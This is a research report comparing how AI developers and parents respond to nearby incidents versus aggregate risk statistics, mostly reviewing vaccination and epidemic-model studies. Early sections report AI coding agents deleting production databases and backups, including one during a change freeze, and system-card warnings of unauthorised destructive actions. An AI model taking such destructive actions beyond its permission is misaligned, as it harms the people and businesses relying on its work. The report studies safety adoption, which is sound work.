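# Do AI developers adopt safety practices after nearby incidents or after aggregate risk statistics? The evidence, and what research on vaccination behaviour implies

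## The question and the terms it needs

People who can protect themselves against a danger learn about it from cases close to them and from statistics for a whole population. Researchers have studied this difference extensively for vaccination, and epidemic models suggest that the kind of information people act on changes how far a disease spreads. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence face a comparable choice about whether to take precautions, such as testing their systems more thoroughly, limiting what those systems can access, or requiring a person's approval before a risky step. They also learn about dangers from both particular failures and published statistics.

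In September 2026, a school district in Illinois told parents that one student had whooping cough, or pertussis (Foster, 2026, *Herscher school district warns of whooping cough case*). A parent there whose child has missed some vaccine doses might book an appointment that same afternoon. The parent could have acted five weeks earlier, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated its national figures. The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024) now puts coverage with DTaP, the childhood vaccine against whooping cough, at 92.0% for the 2025–26 school year, down from the year before, and exemptions at 4.2%, up from 3.6%. However, the CDC's *Pertussis Surveillance and Trends* shows fewer reported cases in 2026 than at the same time in 2025.

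In the second case, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database (the live one its customers depend on) in April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an AI coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on its own) deleted the data and the backups with a single command, and the outage lasted 30 hours. A team in that position will probably stop letting agents delete live data, but it had grounds to do so earlier. OpenAI had already warned that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The warning appeared in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the document of test results and known risks that comes with a new model. The card also introduced a test that scores models on destructive actions, but PocketOS's agent ran on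 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the score was only weak evidence of how that agent would behave. That summer, reports of damage followed a warning more closely. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes how OpenAI's June system card for GPT-5.6 warned of unauthorised destructive actions, and how users then reported deleted files and, in one instance, a lost production database.

Do the people who build and use AI respond more to nearby incidents than to aggregate risk statistics? No known study compares the two effects among AI developers. The available evidence concerns vaccination, accidents in other industries, and what some AI companies and engineers did after particular events. Words like "near" and "risk" have several meanings in this evidence.

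### Infection, immunity and free-riding

Whooping cough spreads between people through close contact. Modellers therefore represent a population as a network, with people as points and contacts as lines, and let the infection travel only along the lines. In these models, global information means prevalence (the share of the population infected at a given time), and local information means the infection status of a person's own contacts. The two can correspond to very different risks, for example when prevalence is one in a thousand but a person's brother is ill.

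How fast a disease spreads depends on its basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The infection dies out if R0 is below 1 (Bu, Gregory and Mills, 2013, *Efficient local behavioral change strategies to reduce the spread of epidemics*) and can grow if R0 is above 1. If R0 is 4, one case infects four people, and those four infect sixteen. But if three in every four people are immune, a sick person who meets just as many others infects only one on average, and the outbreak stops growing.

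*Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) defines herd immunity as the indirect protection that people who are not immune get from the immune people around them. A more contagious disease requires a larger share of people to be immune (1 − 1/R0 in the simplest models). For measles, Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) gives a threshold of about 95% vaccinated, and all but 11 US states fell below it in the 2025–26 school year. A single threshold fits whooping cough less well because protection from the current vaccine fades with time.

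Herd immunity encourages free-riding, because a person surrounded by immune people can avoid the appointment, the discomfort and perhaps the worry about side effects that come with vaccination, and still stay healthy. Sharma, Menon and colleagues (2017), in *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks mediates emergent collective outcomes*, call this a social dilemma, since each refusal looks sensible to the person who refuses, but the protection disappears if everyone reasons that way. The temptation is stronger when prevalence is low. Protective behaviour that increases as a disease becomes more common is called "prevalence-elastic", and researchers have observed it for measles and HIV. When behaviour follows this pattern, a successful vaccination campaign weakens people's motive to take part in the next one.

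### Who decides, and what they adopt

In this report, an AI developer is a company that trains AI models or builds AI products. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system. A software developer is an individual who writes software, here usually with AI tools. The PocketOS deletion involved all three. Anthropic trained the model and another company makes Cursor, the coding tool that ran it, so both are AI developers. PocketOS was the deployer. Its founder, Jer Crane, was acting as a software developer. He had given the agent a routine task, according to Notebookcheck.

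They could have prevented the loss in different ways. Anthropic can retrain the model, Cursor's maker can add a confirmation step, PocketOS can keep the password to its live data away from the agent, and Crane can read each command before it runs. A survey of software developers is therefore weak evidence of what an AI developer will do, even when both have heard the same story.

A safety practice is a repeatable measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as testing before release, access limits or human approval of risky actions. A standing rule that a person must approve every deletion is a safety practice. So is keeping backups where an AI agent cannot reach them, which makes a deletion less damaging but no less likely. A one-off repair, such as restoring a lost database, does not count, and neither does an announcement that a company takes safety seriously.

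### What "nearby" means

A parent who says that whooping cough is close may mean that their own child has it, or that someone with a tie to the family does, such as a classmate or a cousin. They may also mean that it is in their area. Lawrence Journal-World's *Douglas County whooping cough cases elevated to outbreak* (2026) reported an outbreak in a Kansas county, where most readers will not have known any of the patients. Or the parent may only have seen a frightening report that they remember.

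The same four meanings apply to AI. A company's own agent may delete its data, or a close supplier's agent may do so. The victim may instead be a stranger in the same line of business, or the story may be widely publicised. Crane's account of the deletion drew 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck, and few of those readers can have had any connection with PocketOS.

In this report, an own incident is a harmful failure in the decision-maker's own system or organisation. A peer incident is a failure at another organisation that the decision-maker knows of and regards as similar. A nearby incident is either of these. Salience, or vividness, is how strongly a piece of information draws attention, regardless of what it indicates about the true risk. Salience alone does not make an incident nearby. Ties between organisations matter because they tend to carry news of failures, and a shared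 line of business matters because it tends to make organisations seem similar, but neither alone makes an incident a peer incident.

By this standard, the same event is nearer to some organisations than to others. The PocketOS deletion was an own incident for PocketOS and for the two AI developers whose systems carried it out. It is a peer incident for another startup that has heard the story and runs the same agent with the same access. For a law firm that uses AI to transcribe meetings, it is probably just news.

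The phrase "regards as similar" describes a decision-maker's private judgment. If researchers infer that judgment from a company's reaction, they can never find a company that ignores peer incidents, because they would assume that any company that didn't react saw no similarity. They need to define similarity before looking at reactions, using something observable such as the same model or the same kind of access.

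Whether a developer has had an AI incident of its own can also be disputed. Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of outages, and reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the staff meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was a user error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread. On that account, there was no AI failure to learn from. Amazon's records may show none even if the account is wrong, and anyone who later uses them to count Amazon's responses to its own AI incidents will repeat the misclassification.

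### What an aggregate risk figure is

An aggregate risk figure is a published number for a whole population of systems or firms. It may be a count, a rate or a probability estimated by experts, and a decision-maker can reasonably trust one of these and not another.

Counts are the easiest figures to publish, but they are also the hardest to interpret. ContagionLive's *Pertussis Cases Surge in Young Children, Adolescents Due to Reduced Vaccine Uptake* (2026) reports that the United States recorded 7,063 cases of whooping cough in 2023, 43,321 in 2024 and 28,783 in 2025. A count goes up when a disease spreads, but also when doctors test for it more often, and the CDC says experts believe that much whooping cough goes unrecognised and unreported. Counts of AI incidents are even harder to interpret. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, lists 188 cases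 in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Without knowing how many tasks agents completed over the same period, readers can't tell whether 188 cases indicate a serious hazard or a very small one.

A rate supplies the missing denominator, as in cases per 100,000 people or deletions per thousand tasks. Vaccination coverage is also a rate, but it measures protection rather than disease, so readers must infer the danger.

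An expert probability, by contrast, is an estimate by informed people of how likely an event is. Often the event has never happened, as with a catastrophe caused by an AI system, so there may be no past cases to check the estimate against. A company that disregards such an estimate may doubt the experts rather than statistics in general.

### Cases at the edge of the definitions

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. The amount of press coverage was the same for all of Replit's rivals, but how close the incident was to each depended on its product. For a rival whose agents can also write to live databases, it is a fair example of a peer incident. A rival whose product only suggests lines of code could reasonably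 see it as vivid but remote.

A failure rate for a developer's own product is near but statistical. If OpenAI's staff learn how often their own coding model destroys data, the rate concerns them as directly as any incident could, but it doesn't identify a particular victim. Because it covers only one of OpenAI's own products, it isn't an aggregate risk figure for OpenAI. Once it is published, a deployer reads it as a figure for every installation of that model and has to guess whether its own will behave like the average. State-level vaccination figures are similar for parents. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the share of Texas kindergartners up to date on DTaP fell from almost 97% to 93% between 2019 and 2024. These figures are closer to a Texan than the national figure is, but just as abstract.

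An incident database provides both accounts of individual incidents and aggregate totals. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives a short account of the event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard. An engineer might read about that case or see only the monitor's yearly total. Knowing that a company consulted an incident database is therefore not enough to tell which kind of information influenced it.

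A developer may also change its practices after an alarming test result on a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a similar case. In trial runs, the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI changed the training to reward the model for leaving such edits alone, and built a new test to check that the change had worked. The finding was not an incident, since the card describes no injured customer, and it was not a population statistic either. Test results therefore need their own category, because a tally that sorts every change of practice into "after an incident" or "after a statistic" would misclassify the changes that follow them.

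### Three comparisons inside one question

*Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases*, an epidemiology review by Funk, Salathé and Jansen (2010), classifies information by its source and its type. The source is local if the information comes from a person's social or spatial neighbourhood, and global if the information is available to everyone. The type is prevalence-based if the information directly concerns how common the disease is, and belief-based if it can spread at least partly independently of the disease, like the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism.

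| | Prevalence-based | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|
| Local | How many of one's contacts are ill | A friend's conviction that the vaccine is harmful |
| Global | The published national prevalence | A vaccine rumour that fills the media |

The scheme also works for people making business decisions. *Modeling Dynamic Human Behavioral Changes in Animal Disease Models* applies it to farmers, who get local information from neighbouring farmers and global information from sources such as national television and government information services. But the scheme classifies modellers' assumptions, which may not match what people do. Verelst, Willem and Beutels (2016), in *Behavioural change models for infectious disease transmission*, reviewed 178 papers and found that only 15% used any real-life data.

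It also fits the question about AI imperfectly. Expert probabilities are global, but they can change with opinion while the failure rate stays the same, which makes them closer to belief. Local information in the models is often a number too, the count or fraction of infected contacts. In the models of Sharma and colleagues and of Herrera and Meyers (2018, *Local risk perception enhances epidemic control*), anyone who catches the disease recovers with immunity and no longer has to decide whether to vaccinate. Local information in those models therefore resembles a peer incident. The models have no equivalent of an own incident, after which a company is still exposed and still has to choose whether to adopt safety practices.

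"More after incidents than after statistics" therefore bundles three comparisons: near against far, a case against a number, and something experienced against something described.

| What reaches a company | Distance | Form | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agent deletes its database | Near | Case | Experienced |
| It reads that a similar firm lost a database | Near | Case | Described |
| It reads a viral story from an unrelated business | Far | Case | Described |
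| Its managers read the failure rate of their own product | Near | Number | Described |
| It reads a failure rate for the whole industry | Far | Number | Described |

A company's own accidents differ from industry statistics in distance, form and experience, so a study that finds companies reacting to the first and ignoring the second cannot show which difference mattered. To isolate distance, a researcher would show some teams the failure rate of their own tool and others the rate for tools in general. To isolate form, the researcher would tell one group about a single deletion by a given tool and another group how often that tool deletes things. Experience is harder to assign at random, but a researcher can compare teams that lost data with similar teams that read a full account of the loss. Outside experiments, a statistic can also describe nearby events, as it did for Auckland parents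 in November 2026. Herriman (2026), in *New Zealand*, reported that month that 21 Auckland schools had cases of whooping cough, up from four in September.

### How many, how soon and which ones

"Adopt" also covers three questions: how many companies take up a safety practice, how soon they do it, and whether the ones that do are the ones whose systems are most dangerous. The answers can differ. In Herrera and Meyers's simulations, almost everyone who followed global prevalence eventually vaccinated, but they still suffered more infections than people who watched their own contacts. The paper describes this pattern as "too much too late". Vaccination came late, and coverage was lowest among the people with the most contacts, who ran the highest risk.

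For AI, the number of companies that require human approval before an agent deletes data would measure the amount of adoption, but not its timing or targeting. A company that adopts the rule a week after an agent deletes a customer's database is too late to save that database, though it may be in time to protect the next customer's. A company whose agents can only draft emails would increase the count by adopting the rule, but would prevent almost no harm. One company without the rule whose agents run payment systems could matter more than all the others together.

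## How epidemic models compare local and global information

The simulations behind the phrase "too much too late" use roughly the same method as other models of their kind. A modeller sets a rule for how people respond to news of a disease, lets the disease spread among simulated people who follow that rule, and counts who falls ill. Because the rule is assumed, these models can show what would happen if people responded to illness among their own contacts or to national figures, but they can't show which kind of information people actually respond to.

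### Three rules for deciding when to vaccinate

Herrera and Meyers simulated 10,000 people with ten contacts each on average. Most have only a few contacts and a small number have many, which is the pattern researchers have estimated for cities. One randomly chosen person starts out infected. Anyone who catches the disease is infectious for seven days and then recovers with immunity. Every day, each person still at risk decides whether to get the vaccine, which is always available and gives complete protection at once.

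The contagiousness of the disease enters through its transmissibility, T, the chance that an infected person passes the disease to a given contact at some point in those seven days. In this network T is R0 divided by about 18, so an R0 of 2 gives a T of about 0.11. (The divisor is larger than ten because people with many contacts are more likely to catch the disease, and then have more people to give it to.)

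The paper compares three rules:

- Count rule: v = 1 − (1 − T)^n
- Share rule: v = 1 − (1 − T)^(10 × n/k)
- Global rule: v = 1 − (1 − T)^(10 × I/N)

Here v is the probability that a person vaccinates on a given day, n is the number of that person's contacts who are infected, and k is the person's total number of contacts. I is the number of infected people in the population and N is the population size, so I/N is the prevalence. The 10 is the average number of contacts, and it converts a share or a prevalence into the number of infected contacts a typical person would have.

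The count rule is the easiest to interpret. The chance that one infected contact does not pass on the disease is 1 − T, and the chance that none of n contacts do is (1 − T)^n. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them does. Someone who follows the count rule therefore vaccinates with a probability close to their real risk of infection, or slightly above it if some of the contacts have nearly recovered. All three rules give the same answer for a person with exactly ten contacts who are ill at the same rate as everyone else. For other people the answers can differ widely, as they do here for R0 = 2 and a prevalence of 1%:

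| Person | Count rule | Share rule | Global rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two contacts infected | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Two of twenty contacts infected | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The person with twenty contacts has nearly twice the risk of infection, because two people could infect them instead of one. Only the count rule reflects this difference. Under the share rule, the person with two contacts behaves as if five people out of ten were ill, and is four times as likely to vaccinate as the person at greater risk. Under the global rule, both have about a 1% chance of vaccinating that day, and so does a third person whose contacts are all healthy.

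### Why more vaccination came with more infection

At R0 = 2, 60% of the population vaccinated under the global rule and 13% caught the disease. Under the count rule, 23% vaccinated and 3% caught it. In a population of 10,000, the global rule would therefore lead to 3,700 more vaccinations and 1,000 more infections than the count rule. Herrera and Meyers also compared each outbreak with one in which nobody vaccinates, and calculated that each vaccination prevented almost two infections under the count rule and less than one under the global rule.

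The formulas help to explain this. Suppose that ten people out of 10,000 are ill, and that each has ten contacts. Under the global rule, everyone has roughly a 0.1% chance of vaccinating that day, so about a dozen people do, scattered across the population. Under the count rule, only the hundred or so people with an infected contact may vaccinate, each with an 11% chance. About a dozen people again vaccinate, but all of them are contacts of someone who is ill, so the outbreak soon runs out of people to infect. Under the global rule, the outbreak continues, prevalence rises, and more people vaccinate in response. Much of the extra vaccination is therefore probably a consequence of the larger outbreak.

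Timing makes the misplacement worse, because people with many contacts tend to be exposed to the disease early, while prevalence is still low and hardly anyone is vaccinating. By the time prevalence is high enough to prompt a wide response, many of them have already been ill, and many of those who then vaccinate might never have needed to. Coverage rises steadily with the number of contacts under the count rule, but is highest among moderately connected people under the share rule. However, people with very few contacts catch the disease less often under the share rule.

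In the simulation, everyone knows the exact prevalence every day and responds to it promptly, so ignoring the statistics doesn't explain these results. But the figure is the same for everyone, so the people in most danger can't learn from it that they should act first.

The ranking of the three rules held for every R0 between 1 and 10. It depends partly on the shape of the network. When everyone has the same number of contacts, watching them still works better than watching prevalence, but takes far more vaccinations to get the same benefit. When contacts are even more unequal, the advantage grows. In a supplement, Herrera and Meyers also tried a vaccine that takes effect after a day and protects only 80% of recipients, and found much the same pattern. The result changed slightly when people vaccinated only once their perceived risk passed a set level. For middling levels, the share rule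 then prevented more infections than the count rule, but required about twice as many vaccinations.

More recent work supports the finding that counts are more useful than shares. In *Higher-order adaptive behaviors outperform pairwise strategies in mitigating contagion dynamics*, Mancastroppa, Karsai and Barrat (2026) modelled people who become more careful instead of vaccinating, and a disease that people can catch again after recovering. Each person's baseline chance of catching or passing on the disease is multiplied by e^(−f), where f is their level of alarm. If f is the share of contacts who are ill, the person in the table with one ill contact out of two has an f of 0.5, which reduces the baseline chance by about 40%. The person with two ill contacts out of twenty reduces it by about 10%. If f is instead the number of ill contacts divided by an average of ten contacts, the reductions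 are about 10% and 18%, respectively.

In the model by Mancastroppa and colleagues, people can also respond to groups, such as a ward or a team, in which more than a set fraction of the other members are ill. Responding to the number of such groups contained the disease better than responding to the share of ill contacts, and people gave up less social contact in total. The reason is similar to the one in the vaccination model. Alarm was concentrated among people who belong to many groups, and in large groups, which keep an outbreak going. The study compares kinds of local information and does not test responses to global information.

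### When other people's immunity makes vaccination look unnecessary

Simulated people who follow these vaccination rules never ask whether their contacts are immune. A real person might, and might decide to free-ride. Sharma, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks can mediate emergent collective outcomes*, the published version of their 2017 paper, built this temptation into the decision. Each person first forms an estimate of the danger, f:

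f = α × I/N + (1 − α) × n/k

The weight α runs from 0, where people attend only to the share of their own contacts who are ill, to 1, where they attend only to prevalence in the whole population. Herrera and Meyers's second rule also measures local information as a share.

The person then weighs f against g, the share of their contacts who are already immune. The model treats this as a game against an imagined opponent who has the same contacts and the same information. The person looks for a choice that they could not improve on by switching while the opponent stays put, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Vaccinating pays better as f rises, and staying unvaccinated pays better as g rises. This produces four regions, which the paper labels with the names of standard games:

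| | Few contacts immune | Most contacts immune |
|---|---|---|
| Little disease | Prisoner's Dilemma: each player does better unvaccinated, though both would gain if both vaccinated | Deadlock: neither player has a reason to vaccinate |
| Much disease | Harmony: both players vaccinate | Hawk-Dove: each player prefers to do the opposite of the other |

Between these extremes, people vaccinate with some probability. In the paper's main simulations, vaccinating is worth 0.5f + 0.2 if the opponent vaccinates too and 0.5f if not. Staying unvaccinated is worth 0.45g + 0.3 if the opponent vaccinates and 0.45g + 0.002 if not. A player is indifferent between the two choices when the opponent vaccinates with this probability:

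p = (0.5f − 0.45g − 0.002) / 0.098

Because both players are in the same position, each vaccinates with the same probability, p. If the calculated value of p is negative, the players never vaccinate, and if it is above 1, they always do.

If someone has ten contacts, one of them ill and none immune, local information gives an f of 0.1 and a p of about 0.49. Global information at a prevalence of 1% gives a p of about 0.03. If one of the ten contacts is immune, a person using global information won't consider vaccinating until prevalence passes 9.4%, because p is zero or less below that level. With local information, two ill contacts are enough to make p about 0.54. A little immunity among contacts can therefore outweigh a moderate national prevalence, but not a cluster of cases among those contacts.

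Sharma and colleagues ran the model on the real social network of a village in southern India, with 1,180 connected people. With local information, 22% vaccinated and 17% caught the disease, compared with 19% and 42% with global information. Coverage was nearly the same, but people with local information began vaccinating almost immediately, whereas those with global information waited for about two infectious periods, by which time the disease was widespread.

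Global information led to more infections at every R0 tested. The result was the same when the model was rerun with other payoffs, using the 127 of 100,000 randomly drawn sets of values that satisfied its conditions. Vaccination coverage was higher with global information for a middle range of R0, but higher with local information above and below that range. The two vaccination models therefore give the same result for infections but not for adoption. Global information more than doubled vaccination in one of them and slightly reduced it in the village simulation, so neither model supports a general claim that people take up protection more, or less, when they follow statistics.

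But local information could also make outcomes in this model harder to predict. When R0 was close to 1 and α was below 0.5, repeated runs with identical settings split into two groups, one with low final vaccination and one with high. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a close race between infection and vaccination to reach each person first. With global information, the outcomes clustered around a single value. Under local information, a health agency that could predict the average result might still be unable to predict the result in its own town.

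### Acting in step

A figure that everyone sees can also make people start acting together and stop together. *Epidemic spreading under game-based self-quarantine behaviors* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2023) examines this in a model where people can isolate themselves and return later. A person quarantines when the perceived loss from exposure is greater than the loss from quarantine. The loss from exposure is a₁ × (share of contacts infected) + a₂ × (prevalence), where a₁ and a₂ set how sensitive people are to local and global information. The loss from quarantine is 1 − e^(−0.02k), which rises with k, the number of contacts the person gives up.

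For someone with ten contacts, the penalty for quarantining is about 0.18. If only local information counts (a₁ = 1), that person isolates once two of the ten are ill and comes out once fewer than two are. Different people reach that point on different days. If only global information counts (a₂ = 1), everyone with ten contacts isolates when prevalence passes 18% and comes out when it falls back below 18%. People with twenty contacts come out sooner, when prevalence falls below 33%. Each release returns a group of susceptible people to circulation, so infections oscillate as they decline. Huang and colleagues saw the same oscillation in networks built from school friendships, scientific collaborations and commercial sex.

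Greater sensitivity to either kind of information reduced the epidemic, but the two kinds had different effects on how many people had to quarantine. As people became more sensitive to global information, the number in quarantine at the peak rose and then levelled off. As they became more sensitive to local information, the number rose at first and then fell, because very alert people contained the first cases before most of the population had any reason to isolate.

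*Herd Immunity with Spatial Adaptation Based on Global Prevalence Information* (Panicker and Sasidevan, 2025) examines how strongly people would have to react to a global prevalence figure. In its model, the disease passes between people within a certain distance of each other, and those who take precautions shorten that distance. If the fraction of people taking precautions is constant, it must reach a minimum level to stop an outbreak from growing. When the precautions are close to perfect, that minimum becomes the familiar 1 − 1/R0.

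Letting the fraction taking precautions rise in proportion to prevalence worked no better than keeping it constant. When one person in 400 is infected, a proportional response means that only one person in 400 takes precautions, which is far too few to stop the disease from taking off. Panicker and Sasidevan therefore tried fractions of the form i^m, where i is the prevalence and a smaller m means a faster early reaction. In their main example, m had to be as low as 0.0023 if only infected people took precautions. At a prevalence of one in 400, this means that nearly 99% of them take precautions from the first case. The numbers are extreme because the disease in this example is far more contagious than measles, but any response that starts from zero when prevalence is zero has little effect when an outbreak is easiest to stop. This fits earlier findings, described in *Tweets vs Pathogen Spread*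 (2025), that information from mass media tends to lower prevalence without changing how contagious a disease must be to spread at all.

If the published figure leads people to overestimate prevalence, a slower response can be enough to prevent an epidemic, but if it leads them to underestimate prevalence, they have to react even faster.

The third response that Panicker and Sasidevan tested resembles a lockdown. Few people take precautions until prevalence nears a trigger level, 25% in their example, and then most of them do. When the switch was very abrupt and people mixed freely, prevalence oscillated because everyone took precautions once it crossed the trigger and relaxed once it fell. The lowest peak came from a switch of intermediate sharpness. The study shows that the results of responding to global prevalence depend on how sharply people respond, but it includes no local rule, so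 it doesn't show whether people would do better by watching their contacts.

Old information can also produce waves. In *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025), waves of a fast-moving and highly infectious disease required an average delay of 10 to 20 days or more between infections and people's response. With an R0 of about 2 and an average delay of 14 days, waves appeared only if nearly everyone was reacting to news of about the same age. Delay alone does not seem to be enough, since waves in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) also required a sufficiently strong reaction. One change to that model, which lengthened the delay but weakened the reaction, made waves less likely. A published figure that is two weeks out of date may therefore do little damage if people respond to it mildly.

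### Where the rules come from

All of these results depend on the rules the modellers chose for how people behave. In Herrera and Meyers's simulations, a person who thinks they have a 25% chance of infection has a 25% chance of vaccinating. Sharma and colleagues assume that people are well informed and pursue their own interests rationally, and present this as a benchmark others can extend. Panicker and Sasidevan chose their three response curves to cover a wide range of possible behaviour. None of these modellers checked their rules against what people did during an outbreak.

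An exception is *Dueling biological and social contagions*, a 2017 paper by Fu, Christakis and Fowler, which used real data on friends, flu and vaccination. In their model, people respond more strongly to a friend's flu than to a friend's vaccination, but the size of the epidemic depends much more on how far people copy each other's vaccination decisions. The three vaccination rules and the game leave out copying, so if it matters as much as this model suggests, they omit one of the main ways protection spreads. *Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles* (2026) similarly criticises most formal models for treating risk perception as something each individual forms alone, when communities also shape it.

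### When watching one's contacts fails

Local information helps only if people can tell that a contact is ill, and Bu and colleagues point out that they often can't. Some diseases spread before symptoms appear, so neither the infected person nor the contact knows that meeting is risky. Even when there are symptoms, people may learn of them only after they have been infected. At the very start of an epidemic, hardly anyone has an infected contact to react to.

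One study simulated a disease that lasts five days, and varied how many of those days pass without symptoms. People responded to illness by cutting contacts that linked them to other communities. The longer the silent phase, the larger the epidemic. Warnings that travelled from person to person could make up for this, because people then acted on news of illness nearby without waiting for symptoms of their own, but how long a silent phase they could make up for depended on the network. In an artificial network of 10,000 people in tight communities, the epidemic was smaller with four silent days and fast-moving warnings than with one silent day and no warnings. In a network based on links between blogs, the same warnings made up for two silent days but had no effect when the silent phase lasted three days or more.

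A contact can also be a poor guide to a person's risk when the disease doesn't spread between them. Someone may hear mostly from friends in another city but catch the disease from strangers on the bus. Herrera and Meyers discuss an earlier model by Massaro and Bagnoli with two networks, one that carries the infection and one that carries news of it. In that model, vaccination protected people better the more the networks overlapped. Herrera and Meyers' own simulations assume complete overlap, and also that every contact is equally likely to pass on the disease. If people with many contacts spend less time with each, risk is more even across the population, and the benefit of watching one's contacts shrinks.

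Varying the delay between vaccination and protection did not change the main pattern in the simulations, but Herrera and Meyers expect their conclusion to hold mainly for measures that work fairly quickly in the middle of an outbreak. They say it may not apply to measures that people take early on or that take effect slowly. Someone who starts a slow course of protection when a friend falls ill may well catch the disease before being protected.

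The more recent *Localized risk perception triggers early behavioral adaptations in epidemics on networks* (Espinoza, Calvo-Monge and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason not to rely on local information alone. It simulates people who temporarily drop contacts when the risk from infected neighbours outweighs the benefits of company. They look about a week ahead but know nothing about the wider epidemic or what others are doing. Their choices lowered and delayed the peak of the epidemic compared with a population that didn't react. However, the total reduction in contacts was greatest before the peak, when many healthy people each cut their contacts a little. At the peak, the few people still at risk each cut theirs a lot, but the total reduction was smaller. In earlier models without a network, where everyone faces the same prevalence, the total reduction was greatest at the peak.

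Espinoza and colleagues conclude that what is best for each individual is not best for the population, partly because people lack global information. This is weaker evidence against local information than it may seem, because they did not run a version of their network in which people follow prevalence, so they can't say whether fewer people would have fallen ill. Early effort is also what made local information effective in the vaccination models. No known model from 2025 or 2026 directly compares the two kinds of information and finds more infections when people follow local information.

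The older study by Bu and colleagues comes closer to such a result. In one set of simulations, the whole population cut some contacts before the disease arrived, as if everyone had followed a public warning. In another, people cut contacts only once they were ill themselves. When each person gave up only a small share of their contacts, the early warning led to smaller epidemics. When each could give up 15%, the two approaches worked about equally well in the network of tight communities, but the population lost about a tenth of its contacts with the early warning and almost none when people waited until they were ill. When the warning came after the disease had begun to spread, longer delays led to larger epidemics, and after a long enough delay even well-chosen cuts did no better than random ones.

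## What people do when disease is close to them

Parents respond to illness near them, at least when the disease is whooping cough and their child is due to start school. Most of the evidence comes from US counties, where whooping cough is common enough to study. In the largest dataset, about half of county-years (one county in one year) had at least one case of whooping cough, compared with 5% for measles.

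### Whooping cough and school entry

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, collected data on the share of children entering kindergarten in each county who had received any whooping cough vaccine, covering 7,472 county-years in 12 states. She matched each share with the number of cases in that county the year before. Because some counties always have more vaccination and less disease than others, she compared each county with itself in other years. Children who are up to date have had several doses by kindergarten, so any increase must come from parents catching up on doses their children had missed.

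After the largest outbreaks (the top 5% of county-years with any cases), the share of children vaccinated against whooping cough rose by 1.2 percentage points. Only about 4% of children had been unvaccinated, so an outbreak of that size led to vaccination for 28% of the children who would otherwise have started school unvaccinated.

Smaller outbreaks had a surprisingly large effect for their size. About five cases in a county raised vaccination by 0.4 points, or roughly 20 more children in an average county, while about 150 cases raised it by 1.2 points, so the response per case was about ten times larger in the smaller outbreaks. These results don't show that a single case is enough to raise vaccination, because the estimated effect of the smallest outbreaks was 0.2 points, which Oster could not distinguish from zero.

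Parents also seem to respond to both the number of cases and the rate. The effect of a given number of cases per 100,000 people was about twice as large in the most populous counties, where the same rate means more cases. The rate still helped to predict vaccination after Oster accounted for the number of cases.

Oster found no sign that vaccination rose before outbreaks, as it might have if something else, such as a change in attitudes, had affected both disease and vaccination. Low vaccination can also cause outbreaks, but this would make the estimated response look smaller than it is. She also found that vaccination rose among 11-year-olds, by 6.8 points after the largest outbreaks, and that measles vaccination rose after a county had 15 or more measles cases, though the measles result is based on very few outbreaks.

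Outbreaks were generally not followed by more whooping cough the next year. The largest were, with about 22 extra cases the next year and 20 fewer the year after that. Oster concludes that parents were not responding to a real change in future risk, and attributes their behaviour to salience. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), calls the behaviour "myopic and irrational". That may be too harsh, because a parent who vaccinates a child during an outbreak is responding to a real danger, even if it has passed by the following year, and yearly data can't be used to identify which parents did so.

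Google searches for whooping cough and its vaccine rose in the month of an outbreak and returned to normal within a month or two, while searches about vaccine dangers did not rise. Outbreaks affected vaccination most when they came in the year before a child started school, when parents must either vaccinate or obtain an exemption. This suggests that brief worry may matter most when it coincides with a deadline.

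Oster's method can't show how parents respond to national statistics. Every county has the same national figure in a given year, so when she removed the changes that all counties shared, she also removed any response to that figure.

### Whether people hear about the outbreak

Parents can't respond to an outbreak they haven't heard of, and Oster found large differences between places depending on how they handle the news. She surveyed state and county health departments, most of which set the threshold for an outbreak at one to three cases. Almost all of them notify a school when one of its pupils has whooping cough. A state or regional office coordinates the response in four of the 12 states (Alabama, Michigan, North Dakota and Oregon), while each county decides for itself in the other eight.

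| Size of outbreak, among county-years with any cases | Rise in vaccination, state or region coordinates | Rise in vaccination, county decides |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest half | 0.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Next quarter | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Next fifth | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Largest 5% | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |

In the states where counties decide, there was little sign of a response except to the largest outbreaks, although the disease was just as close. Searches for whooping cough also rose about five times as much per case in the centrally coordinated states. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the states where counties decide include California, Texas and New York, where one more case is a much smaller part of the state's news.

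Oster also compared counties within the eight states, using answers from 137 counties. The largest outbreaks raised vaccination by 1.6 points more in counties that routinely notify the media, and by 1.7 points more in counties that declare an outbreak after one or two cases instead of three or more. But the largest outbreaks would meet either threshold, so the lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. Oster suggests that counties with a low threshold may take whooping cough more seriously. She treats all of this as suggestive, since four states are too few to separate the effect of central coordination from other differences between the states.

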